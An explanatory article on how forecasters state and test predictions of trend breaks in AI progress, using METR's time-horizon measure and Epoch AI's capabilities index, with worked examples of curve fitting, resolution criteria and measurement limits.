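# How forecasters specify and test predictions of trend breaks in AI progress

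## How AI progress is measured and what counts as a break in its trend

Most people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) plot some measure of what AI systems can do against the date, draw a line through the points and extend it. A trend break is a lasting change in the measure's level, rate or direction, relative to a stated earlier trend. Forecasters make a turning-point forecast when they predict a break and name the period in which it will come, and an open-ended extrapolation when they extend the line without saying when or how the trend will end.

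Most of this work uses two data series. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the time horizon, which rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The researchers timed skilled professionals on software tasks of very different lengths. Picking the shell script out of four file names took people 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and rewriting parts of a trading simulator to run on graphics chips took 8 hours. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded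 how often each model succeeded.

Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR describes that decline with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it out. Let p be the probability that a given model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

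The left side is the log-odds of success, using the natural logarithm. Here α is the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which p is one half. The log-odds are zero at that length, so log₂ t = α/β, and the horizon is 2^(α/β).

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.6, the curve gives GPT-4 a 77% chance of completing a one-minute task, 50% at 4 minutes, 23% at 16 minutes and 8% at about an hour. Its 80% horizon is roughly 48 seconds, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio between the two horizons in their data.

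A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do, as METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

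By February 2026 the horizon had reached about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Raw scores on different tests are not directly comparable. A model that gets 40% on a hard mathematics test may be far more capable than one that gets 80% on an easy reading test, and few models have scores on every test. The ECI addresses this with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods also used to grade human exams. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, from a single table of results.

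In a hypothetical case, model A scores 80% on test X and model B scores 40% on test Y. They have no test in common, but model C scored 80% on X and 20% on Y. A and C are therefore about equally able, and B is better than C, so B must also be better than A, even though its raw score is half as high. The ECI makes such comparisons for well over a hundred models at once by finding the set of model abilities and test difficulties that most closely reproduces all the scores in the table.

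The ECI's units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the ECI can draw on many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside unit such as human working time, but that this also makes its scores harder to interpret. For example, no one knows how much more office work a model can do if its score rises by ten points.

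### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to state the pace is the doubling time, D. If the horizon today is h₀, then after a time t it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 4 minutes becomes 8 minutes after seven months, 16 after fourteen and 32 after twenty-one. On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the floor for years and then shoots upward. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so that the step from 4 to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

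log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend in the line means that the doubling time has changed.

The ECI doesn't need such an axis because it already measures ability in log-odds, the same scale as α in the horizon formula. Steady progress therefore appears as a constant number of points per year. A steady gain of five points a year, like a constant doubling time, is not a break in the trend.

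Forecasters who work with these series use "acceleration" only for a shorter doubling time or more ECI points per year. A time horizon that doubles every seven months gains more minutes each year than the year before, which is acceleration in the everyday sense, but it is still on the same exponential trend.

The best-known estimate of the horizon's doubling time, seven months, comes from Kwa and colleagues, who calculated it in March 2025 from models released between 2019 and early 2025. METR (2026) updated the estimate in January 2026 using a larger set of 228 tasks. It found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year. The three estimates describe the same series and differ only in their starting date, so anyone who claims a break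 has to specify which earlier trend they mean.

Later work has not overturned the finding of fast growth. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons of individual models were less stable. The same month, METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still rising quickly and are becoming harder to measure.

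### Three curves and the futures they imply

Most arguments about where a trend is going are arguments about which of three curves it follows.

The exponential is y = y₀ × e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. The formula has no upper limit or end date. A forecaster who extends it assumes that whatever has produced the growth so far will keep producing it at the same rate.

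The sigmoid, or S-curve, is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. At t₀ the quantity has reached half of K. Long before then, the curve is almost the same as an exponential. For example, a series might start at 1, double every period at first, and have a ceiling of 1,000. After four periods the exponential is at 16 and the sigmoid at 15.8. After seven they are at 128 and 114, and after ten at 1,024 and 506. Over the first five periods, no realistic measurement could distinguish the two curves.

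One reason METR gives for not fitting a sigmoid to its data is that, with only the left side of the curve available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This makes a ceiling hard to estimate but leaves open whether one exists.

The hyperbola is y = A / (T − t), where y grows without limit as the date t approaches T. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With A and T both equal to 10, the series starts at 1 and reaches 2 at time 5, 4 at time 7.5 and 8 at time 8.75. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends upward throughout. No real quantity becomes infinite, so T is best read as the latest date by which the formula must have stopped applying. People use this curve when they expect AI to speed up its own development, with each gain shortening the wait for the next.

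Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fit the data for AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A good fit to past data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three curves can stay close together for a while and then diverge.

### Five kinds of break

The table shows an invented time horizon, in minutes, measured every six months. In each row, it doubles every six months up to the fourth reading. The breakpoint, the date when the trend changes level or slope, comes just after that. The last column gives the slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

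| What happens | Before | After | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 160, 320, 640 | 1 |
| Faster slope | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 320, 1,280, 5,120 | 2 |
| Slower slope | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 113, 160, 226 | 0.5 |
| One-off jump | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 480, 960, 1,920 | 1 |
| Plateau | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 80, 80, 80 | 0 |
| Reversal | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 60, 45, 34 | −0.4 |

With a faster slope, the doubling time falls from six months to three, and the gap from the old trend keeps widening. A one-off jump raises the series to three times its expected value, after which growth resumes its old pace, so the new line runs parallel to the old one on a logarithmic chart. The difference matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, but the first reading after the break hardly distinguishes the two cases. Both are well above the expected 160, and the jump looks more dramatic at 480 than the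 faster slope does at 320. Forecasters need the second and third readings to tell them apart.

A slower slope and a plateau are also easy to confuse at first. In the slower series, the horizon doubles once a year instead of twice but still eventually passes any given level, whereas a horizon that plateaus never passes levels above the plateau.

Analysts usually track the frontier, the best model to date. Epoch AI, for instance, fits its trend lines only to models that held the top score on release. A series of record scores can't show a reversal, because if every new model were worse than the last, the chart would gain no new points and would look like a plateau. A forecaster who expects a reversal therefore has to choose a series that can fall, such as the average score of each quarter's new models or the amount companies spend on training.

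A real break can also combine a jump with a faster slope. Epoch AI finds that its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The new fitted line also starts nearly 5 points above the old one at the changeover.

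### Probability forecasts and their resolution

A probability forecast gives a probability from 0% to 100% that a statement will turn out to be true, or a range that an outcome is likely to fall within. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI extended its trend for reasoning models to 1 January 2027. It projected a score of about 170 points on that date, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new record-setting model. This is a baseline forecast, which assumes that the trend continues. It leaves a 5% chance of a score below 166 and a 5% chance of one above 176. Someone who expects a break should assign more than 5% to one of these outcomes, and can state how much more.

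Resolving a forecast means establishing whether it came true, which requires resolution criteria, written rules for determining the answer from a named source on a named date. Suppose a forecaster writes, "On 31 December 2027, Epoch AI's page will list a model with an ECI score of 190 or higher. Probability: 20%." If the trend continued at its present slope, it would reach about 184 by then, so a score of 190 would be clearly above it. Anyone can resolve this forecast by checking the highest score on the page that day. The forecast "AI progress will speed up dramatically in the next few years" can't be resolved this way because it gives no measure or threshold and its date is vague.

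If an event that a forecaster gave a 20% probability did happen, that would not prove the forecaster wrong, because such events should happen one time in five. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 20% was the right number, so the forecaster has to be judged on many forecasts. The forecaster's 20% predictions are well calibrated if about a fifth of them come true.

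## What a trend-break forecast has to state

The prediction that an AI trend will end eventually is almost certainly true, because nothing physical grows exponentially forever. A break in the trend would confirm the prediction, but no finite record could refute it, because it has no deadline. After ten more years of steady growth, the trend could still end in the eleventh.

"The trend will continue" has a different weakness. It covers every future reading, so a single one could refute it, but readings never fall exactly on a line. On Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 came in 1.6 points above the line in December 2024 and GPT-5 Pro 2.2 points below it in October 2025, and the trend carried on after both. Anyone who predicts continuation therefore has to say how large a departure counts. If y(t) is the measure and b(t) is the baseline, the refutable version of the claim is

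|y(t) − b(t)| ≤ δ for every date t in the period

where δ is the largest departure that the forecaster will put down to noise. Without a stated δ, the forecaster can explain away any miss.

A turning-point forecast closes both gaps by including a deadline and a size. "In 2027, the ECI will grow at less than half its earlier rate" is false if the ECI grows at half that rate or faster that year. But the forecaster still has to specify several more things before anyone can check this forecast.

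### The parts of the forecast

A forecast has to name a specific measure, because "AI capability" is too vague and even "the ECI" has more than one version. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the general index with 166 points and the mathematics version with 170, but scores 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster who expects a break in mathematics should therefore name the mathematics index. A forecaster who uses the time horizon also has to say whether the axis is linear or logarithmic.

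A trend-break forecast should give its baseline rate as a number, along with the period over which that rate was measured. Epoch AI first described the 2024 speed-up as a change from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15, with the break in April 2024 and data going back to December 2021. Its later analysis, which starts in 2023 and separates reasoning models from the rest, gives rates of 6 and 14 points a year. A forecast of "half the current rate" could therefore mean 7.5 points a year or 7.

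The baseline also needs an error band. To build one, Epoch AI refitted its trend to 500 resampled versions of the data and added the usual scatter of models around the line. The resulting band extends further above the projection than below it. On 1 January 2027, it includes a new record five points above the projection but not one five points below.

A trend-break forecast has to state its direction, because a person who predicts only "a disruption of the trend" can take credit for either a speed-up or a slowdown. It has to state a size for a similar reason. A fall from 14 points a year to 12 is a slowdown, but few people would call it a wall. AI companies that set themselves thresholds for acceleration also have to choose a size.

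The time window needs a start date as well as an end date, or the forecaster can claim a break that had already happened. It also has to be long enough for the break to show in the data. Suppose the record had stopped rising in June 2026, at Claude Fable 5's 162.5 points. The lower edge of Epoch AI's band would have passed that level in mid-September, after about 14 weeks. If growth had only halved, the record would have fallen below the band after about eight months. A three-month window is therefore too short to test a forecast that progress will slow to half speed.

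Short windows also produce false alarms, so the forecaster has to say how long the change must last. Between 7 August and 17 November 2025, the record ECI score rose by only 0.3 points, a rate of about one point a year. A claim in mid-November that progress had stalled would have been proved wrong within days, and by 11 December the record had risen by almost 5 more points.

A forecast has to state which version of its data source it uses, because published scores change. Epoch AI once listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 points, but by September 2026 it listed the model at 153.06. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that the organisation may revisit the two models that fix the scale, which has large effects on scores. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) notes that an early version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7, compared with 150 now. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026)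 also changed the statistical method, with the aim of giving better-justified error ranges and direct comparisons between models.

METR's time-horizon data can also be revised or incomplete. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. It also tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May the list still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecaster who uses a source like this has to decide how the forecast will be resolved if the best model of the year never gets a score.

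A forecast also has to state a probability, because a claim that progress "may slow down" is compatible with any outcome. Finally, it has to state what later observation would show that the break was temporary. Forecasters tend to leave this out, perhaps because it commits them to checking again after the break they predicted has appeared.

### "AI progress will soon hit a wall", rewritten

The claim "AI progress will soon hit a wall" specifies little beyond the direction of change. The table turns it into a forecast that a stranger could resolve. The probabilities are illustrative, but someone who says that something "will" happen presumably thinks it is more than 50% likely.

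| Part | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Measure and axis | The highest ECI score of any model released so far, in points |
| Baseline and its error | 15 points a year; 12-month gains since September 2024 have ranged from 11.5 to 18.4 |
| Direction | Slower |
| Size | A gain of less than 7.5 points, half the baseline |
| Time window | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| How long it must last | The gain over 2027 and 2028 together is less than 15 points |
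| Data source | Epoch AI's ECI page as it stands on 31 March 2028, and again on 31 March 2029 |
| Probability | 60% for a slow 2027; 40% for a slowdown that lasts through 2028 |
| Sign that it was temporary | The gain over the two years together is 23 points or more |

The range of past gains was calculated from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 by comparing the record on each date since 12 September 2024 with the record 12 months later. The smallest gain was 11.5 points, well above 7.5, so ordinary unevenness in release dates should not trigger the forecast.

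The forecaster reads the scores for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 from the same version of the page, because otherwise a revision to the index could look like a change in AI. Waiting three months gives Epoch AI time to score models released in December. If Epoch AI changes the units, the forecaster can restate 7.5 points as three-eighths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is 20 points on the present scale. That fraction stays the same if Epoch AI only shifts or stretches the scale.

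The two-year rule helps distinguish a delayed release from a lasting break. Suppose a company planned to release a much stronger model in December 2027 but released it in January 2028. The record might gain 5 points in 2027 and 25 in 2028. The 60% forecast would have come true, but the total of 30 points is exactly two years of growth at the baseline rate, so there was no lasting break. A total between 15 and 23 points would be a real slowdown, though milder than the forecaster predicted.

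Rewriting the forecast also shows that forecasters mean different things by "wall". A gain of 7.5 points a year is close to the pace Epoch AI found before April 2024, when few people thought AI had stopped improving. A forecaster who means a full stop needs a much lower threshold, such as 2 points. A gain that small is hard to measure, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than 6 points wide.

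### A published forecast with parts missing

Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes a more careful forecast than most about how far AI systems that predict elections, wars and other events can improve. They might level off at or slightly above the best humans, because much of the world is unpredictable, or they might keep improving until they are far beyond any human. Alexander put the odds at about 70–30 in favour of continued improvement, and expected one of the two patterns to be visible "in a year or two".

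He gave a probability and a rough scale of forecasting skill, on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasting system 30, professional human forecasters 35, the best human team between 40 and 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He estimated, by analogy with past advances in forecasting, that AI might reach a maximum of 56 or 65.

He didn't say where "slightly above" ends and "far beyond" begins. If AI systems climb to 50 and stop there, they will have passed the professionals by a wide margin and perhaps only tied with the best team. A system that levels off at 56 would fit parts of both descriptions. He also didn't say how long a flat stretch has to last before it counts as levelling off, or who will compute the scores, some of which he calls rough guesses. Because "a year or two" is short, a score of 40 at the end of it could be an early point on either path.

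A few additions would fix most of this. For example, the forecast could give a 70% chance that by 31 December 2028 an AI system will score at least 50 on a named leaderboard where professionals answer the same questions without AI help. Alexander might not accept that threshold, since he was arguing that a ceiling near human level is unlikely and wasn't setting up a bet. But without some threshold, two readers could see the same scores in 2028 and disagree about whether he was right.

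### Two earlier definitions

Researchers wrote exact definitions of a break before these data series existed. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways advanced AI could arrive. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Suppose an index of world output goes 100, 119, 141, 168, 200 and then jumps to 400 the next year. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. If the index instead goes 100, 103, 106, 109, 113 and then jumps to 226, the takeoff is fast. The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise the four years ending with that doubling would also qualify.

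Christiano's test specifies a measure, two sizes of change and their order, and statisticians already publish the data. It has no date, so it never resolves if world output never doubles within four years or within one. The test is a good way to find out which of two people was right about the shape of a takeoff, but a turning-point forecast would also need a deadline.

AI Impacts, a research project, used a different definition in its search for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and looked for jumps worth at least ten years. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention put it 30 units above the trend, the jump was worth 15 years.

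The measure gives every result in years, so it works for ships, explosives and AI models. On the ECI, the jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 was modest, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6.4 points a year. The slope doubled afterwards, which was a bigger change, but the measure doesn't capture it because it covers only one-off jumps.

Measuring a jump in years still requires choosing how to extend the earlier trend. Suppose a series reads 10, 20, 40 and 80 at six-month intervals, then jumps to 640 six months later. If it had kept doubling every six months, going from 80 to 640 would have taken 18 months, so the jump was worth one year. If it had instead kept rising by 40 every six months, as in the last step before the jump, the same increase would have taken seven years, so the jump was worth six and a half years.

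### The objection that no axis has equal intervals

That choice is a small case of a general problem. Lewis, in an essay he wrote while working for the research organisation Forethought, argues that nobody has a proper vertical axis for AI capability. Such an axis would need equal intervals, so that one unit means the same amount everywhere on it. The Celsius scale has equal intervals, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Exam marks only give an order. A person who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than a person who gets 4, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. Forecasters need equal intervals to talk about rates or acceleration, because both require comparing the sizes of steps.

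Lewis cites METR time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is measured in minutes, that one update added more than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic axis, it added 1.3 doublings. The ECI avoids this odd result, but the spacing of its scores depends on an assumption. Epoch AI uses a logistic curve to convert test scores into ability, and on that curve a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the scores about equally well and would space the models differently.

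A change of axis can create or remove a break. A time horizon that grows from 10 minutes to 20, 40, 80 and 160 accelerates when measured in minutes but rises steadily when measured in doublings. Taking the logarithm a second time makes the growth slow down, with steps of 0.38, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.21. The models are in the same order on all three axes.

Smooth changes of axis like these bend the whole line gradually, whereas the 2024 speed-up looks like a corner. A measurement effect could explain a corner only if the measuring instrument itself changed at about that point, and Lewis thinks it may have. Long tasks are chains of short steps. An AI model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 97% per step it completes the task 54% of the time. A small, steady gain in reliability therefore produces a large gain in score once models reach the longer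 tasks. Similarly, Lewis found that the tests in the ECI published from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Many of the new tests involve mathematics, coding or reasoning in several steps, which suits reasoning models. If he is right, both series show a speed-up in 2024 because they share a distortion.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's method estimates how sharply each test separates models and is designed to correct for it, so the pattern he found would also appear if the correction worked.

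Another known distortion has the opposite effect. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement should therefore make the horizon grow quickly up to half an hour and more slowly after that. Timothy Lee's figures show the opposite. He gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months in the first period and about every three and a half months in the second. The second period is still faster if Opus 4.6's horizon is only 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range. This doesn't answer Lewis's point about sharper tests, but it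 makes it harder to attribute the whole speed-up to distortion in the time-horizon axis.

The best reply to Lewis is to concede that the units are arbitrary and forecast the named measure. A forecast that the top ECI score will rise by less than 7.5 points in 2027 can be judged true or false, however much capability a point represents. The objection applies only when someone concludes from the result that AI progress itself slowed by half.

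Forecasters can also avoid measuring distances by asking whether any model will reach a set level by a set date. At 15 points a year, the record should reach 7.5 points above its starting level around 1 July 2027. The question in the table is whether any model will reach that level by the end of December, six months after the baseline date. Once the forecaster has written down the level and the date, changing the axis can't change the answer as long as the models stay in the same order. The choice of axis still affects which date the baseline assigns to each level, so the forecaster has to fix those dates in advance.

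Alternatively, people can forecast events in the world. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units. For example, people could argue about whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk in terms of security incidents and insurance premiums. He regards economic indicators as the least bad summary of AI as a whole. These indicators can change differently from capability measures. While the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of software engineers first found that AI slowed them down by about 20% and later found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. Forecasts of real-world events matter more to most people, but they usually take longer to resolve, and many things besides AI affect the outcome.

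### When the measure runs out

A forecast about a named measure also depends on that measure staying useful until the forecast resolves. Epoch AI finds that AI tests tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a large set of questions on academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A correct prediction of a plateau on MMLU would therefore not have been evidence of a slowdown in AI progress.

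METR's measure fails in another way, because its error range widens as models begin to solve the longest tasks and nothing is left to show where their ability ends. The range was already wide for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR (2026) estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

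On 8 May 2026 METR published a time-horizon estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, which is eight months of progress at the rate METR measured for models since 2024 (one doubling every 89 days) and about 17 months at the rate for the whole period since 2019. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether the trend has sped up, slowed down or stayed the same.

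Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR usually wants several attempts. According to a reply in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, most tasks over 16 hours also aren't self-contained, and at some point the measure won't be worth maintaining in its original form. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described Mythos as the last point on METR's chart.

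The ECI has no maximum score, and Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests to it, but scores near the top of each test still cause trouble. A perfect score corresponds to infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters because 99% and 99.9% are as far apart in log-odds as 50% and 91%. Tim H reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (November 2026) that the new version of the index depends on this choice.

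A forecaster should therefore write down in advance what happens if the measure runs out. The simplest rule is to cancel the forecast, but that discards the cases in which progress was fastest. Naming a successor measure allows the forecast to be scored, but the data may jump where the two series join. For the time horizon, a forecaster can also use the lower end of the interval, which stays informative for longer than the central estimate. By that rule, Claude Mythos Preview has passed 8 hours but not 16. Planning for the measure to run out is especially important for a forecast that no model would reach 100 hours by the end of 2027, which could be scored as correct only because METR had no tasks long enough to prove it wrong.

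## How forecasters estimate when a trend will bend

A forecaster who has chosen a measure and written its rules still has to pick a date for the break. Some forecasters fit a bending curve to past data and read the date off the curve. Others estimate the date from causes, such as how fast companies can add computing power. A forecaster who trusts neither approach can estimate the date from the trend's age, which requires no knowledge of AI.

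### Fitting a curve that bends

In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models. METR had argued that such a curve would put the inflection point far in the future. Their fitted curve put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the first version of the paper in February 2026.

The two groups reached such different answers partly because they measured error differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon in hours. On that scale, a curve that doubles GPT-4's horizon is off by only 4 minutes, while a curve that is 20% too low for a model with a 5-hour horizon is off by an hour. Their method squares the errors, so the second error counts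 225 times as much as the first. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine where the curve bends.

Their second model treats capability as the product of two parts, the base model's ability and the ability that comes from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. The base curve's inflection point is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026.

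When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A series made of several S-curves can therefore look exponential as long as a new curve starts to climb before the previous one levels off. In this model, progress reaches a plateau unless researchers find another source of improvement as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show whether they will, so forecasters can't date the plateau from the curve alone.

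On the AI models they used for fitting, they reported a mean squared error of 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential. They warned that this comparison isn't fair. METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm, so it was bound to do worse on errors in hours, and their own curve has more parameters to adjust. A better test is to fit each curve without some of the data and compare how well the curves predict it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

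The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes the same claims under a firmer title. Its abstract adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

The sigmoid has three unknowns: the ceiling K, the growth rate r and the inflection date t₀. Long before the inflection, the 1 in the denominator of K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) is tiny beside the exponential term, and the curve is almost exactly

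y ≈ K e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

Forecasters can use early data to estimate r from the steepness of the growth and the product K e^(−r t₀) from its level, but they can't separate the ceiling K from the inflection date t₀. If K doubles and t₀ moves later by one doubling time (ln 2 / r), the product stays the same. With a doubling time of four months, a ceiling 1,000 times higher, or about ten doublings, moves the inflection later by about 40 months.

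The table shows four sigmoids that all start at a horizon of one hour and at first double every four months.

| Ceiling | Horizon at month 12 | Horizon at month 24 | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 7.5 hours | 39 hours | month 27 |
| 1,000 hours | 7.9 hours | 60 hours | month 40 |
| 10,000 hours | 8.0 hours | 64 hours | month 53 |
| 100,000 hours | 8.0 hours | 64 hours | month 66 |

After one year, the lowest and highest curves differ by about 7%, too little to detect in data as noisy as METR's. After two years, the lowest curve has separated from the others, but it is then only three months from its inflection. The other three are still within 7% of each other, although their ceilings range from about six months of full-time work to about fifty years.

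If a forecaster's estimate of the ceiling is off by a factor of 1,000, the predicted date is off by only a little over three years, so the date is easier to estimate. But that error is longer than the period most AI forecasts cover.

### How the sigmoid forecasts fared

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can't double after that. This makes an inflection date of June 2025 simple to test. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so any sigmoid that passed through that point after its inflection would have a ceiling below 4 hours 34 minutes. A fitted curve doesn't have to match any one model exactly, but it can't stay far from the data for long.

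The plain sigmoid failed within weeks of publication. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than five times GPT-5's. Even the bottom of METR's range, 5 hours, is more than double GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5.3-Codex, added the same day, had a horizon of under 6 hours, but a forecast about the frontier depends on the best model. Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring at 16 hours or more.

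The model with separate base and reasoning curves is harder to judge. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flatten. METR's measure had reached its limit in May, two months before the forecasts diverged, but the ECI can serve as a substitute. The highest ECI score rose by about 3.5 points from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence against a plateau starting at midsummer but doesn't rule out a milder slowdown.

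Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, put the paper first in a list of S-curves that people had announced too early. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects that nothing makes it flatten just when someone happens to be analysing it.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. Such a disclaimer also makes it harder to fault them if their forecast fails. But their curve still predicted an inflection at a specific date, and that prediction was wrong.

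Their point about fragility has held up better. The original exponential trend was also too low. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 4 hours in February 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 and below the bottom of that estimate's range.

### A curve with a date built in

Curves can also bend upward at a set date. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, proposes borrowing a formula that the physicist Didier Sornette developed to predict the end of financial bubbles. If H is the logarithm of the time horizon, it is

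H(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

The date t_c is when the present pattern has to end. The exponent m sets the shape of the curve as it approaches that date. If m is between 0 and 1, the curve gets steeper without limit as t_c nears. If m is 1 and the last term is zero, H is a straight line, which corresponds to METR's exponential. The cosine produces small surges and pauses that come closer together as t_c approaches. In markets, Sornette attributes them to traders who alternate between imitating and anticipating each other, and Runchey suggests that AI companies watching each other's releases might do the same.

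Runchey complains that METR commits to an exponential and a doubling time without saying what would make it give up the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time. The complaint has some merit, since METR has revised its doubling time but kept the exponential. Someone who used Sornette's formula could be proved wrong in several ways: t_c could pass without any change, m could fall outside the range, or the surges could fail to appear.

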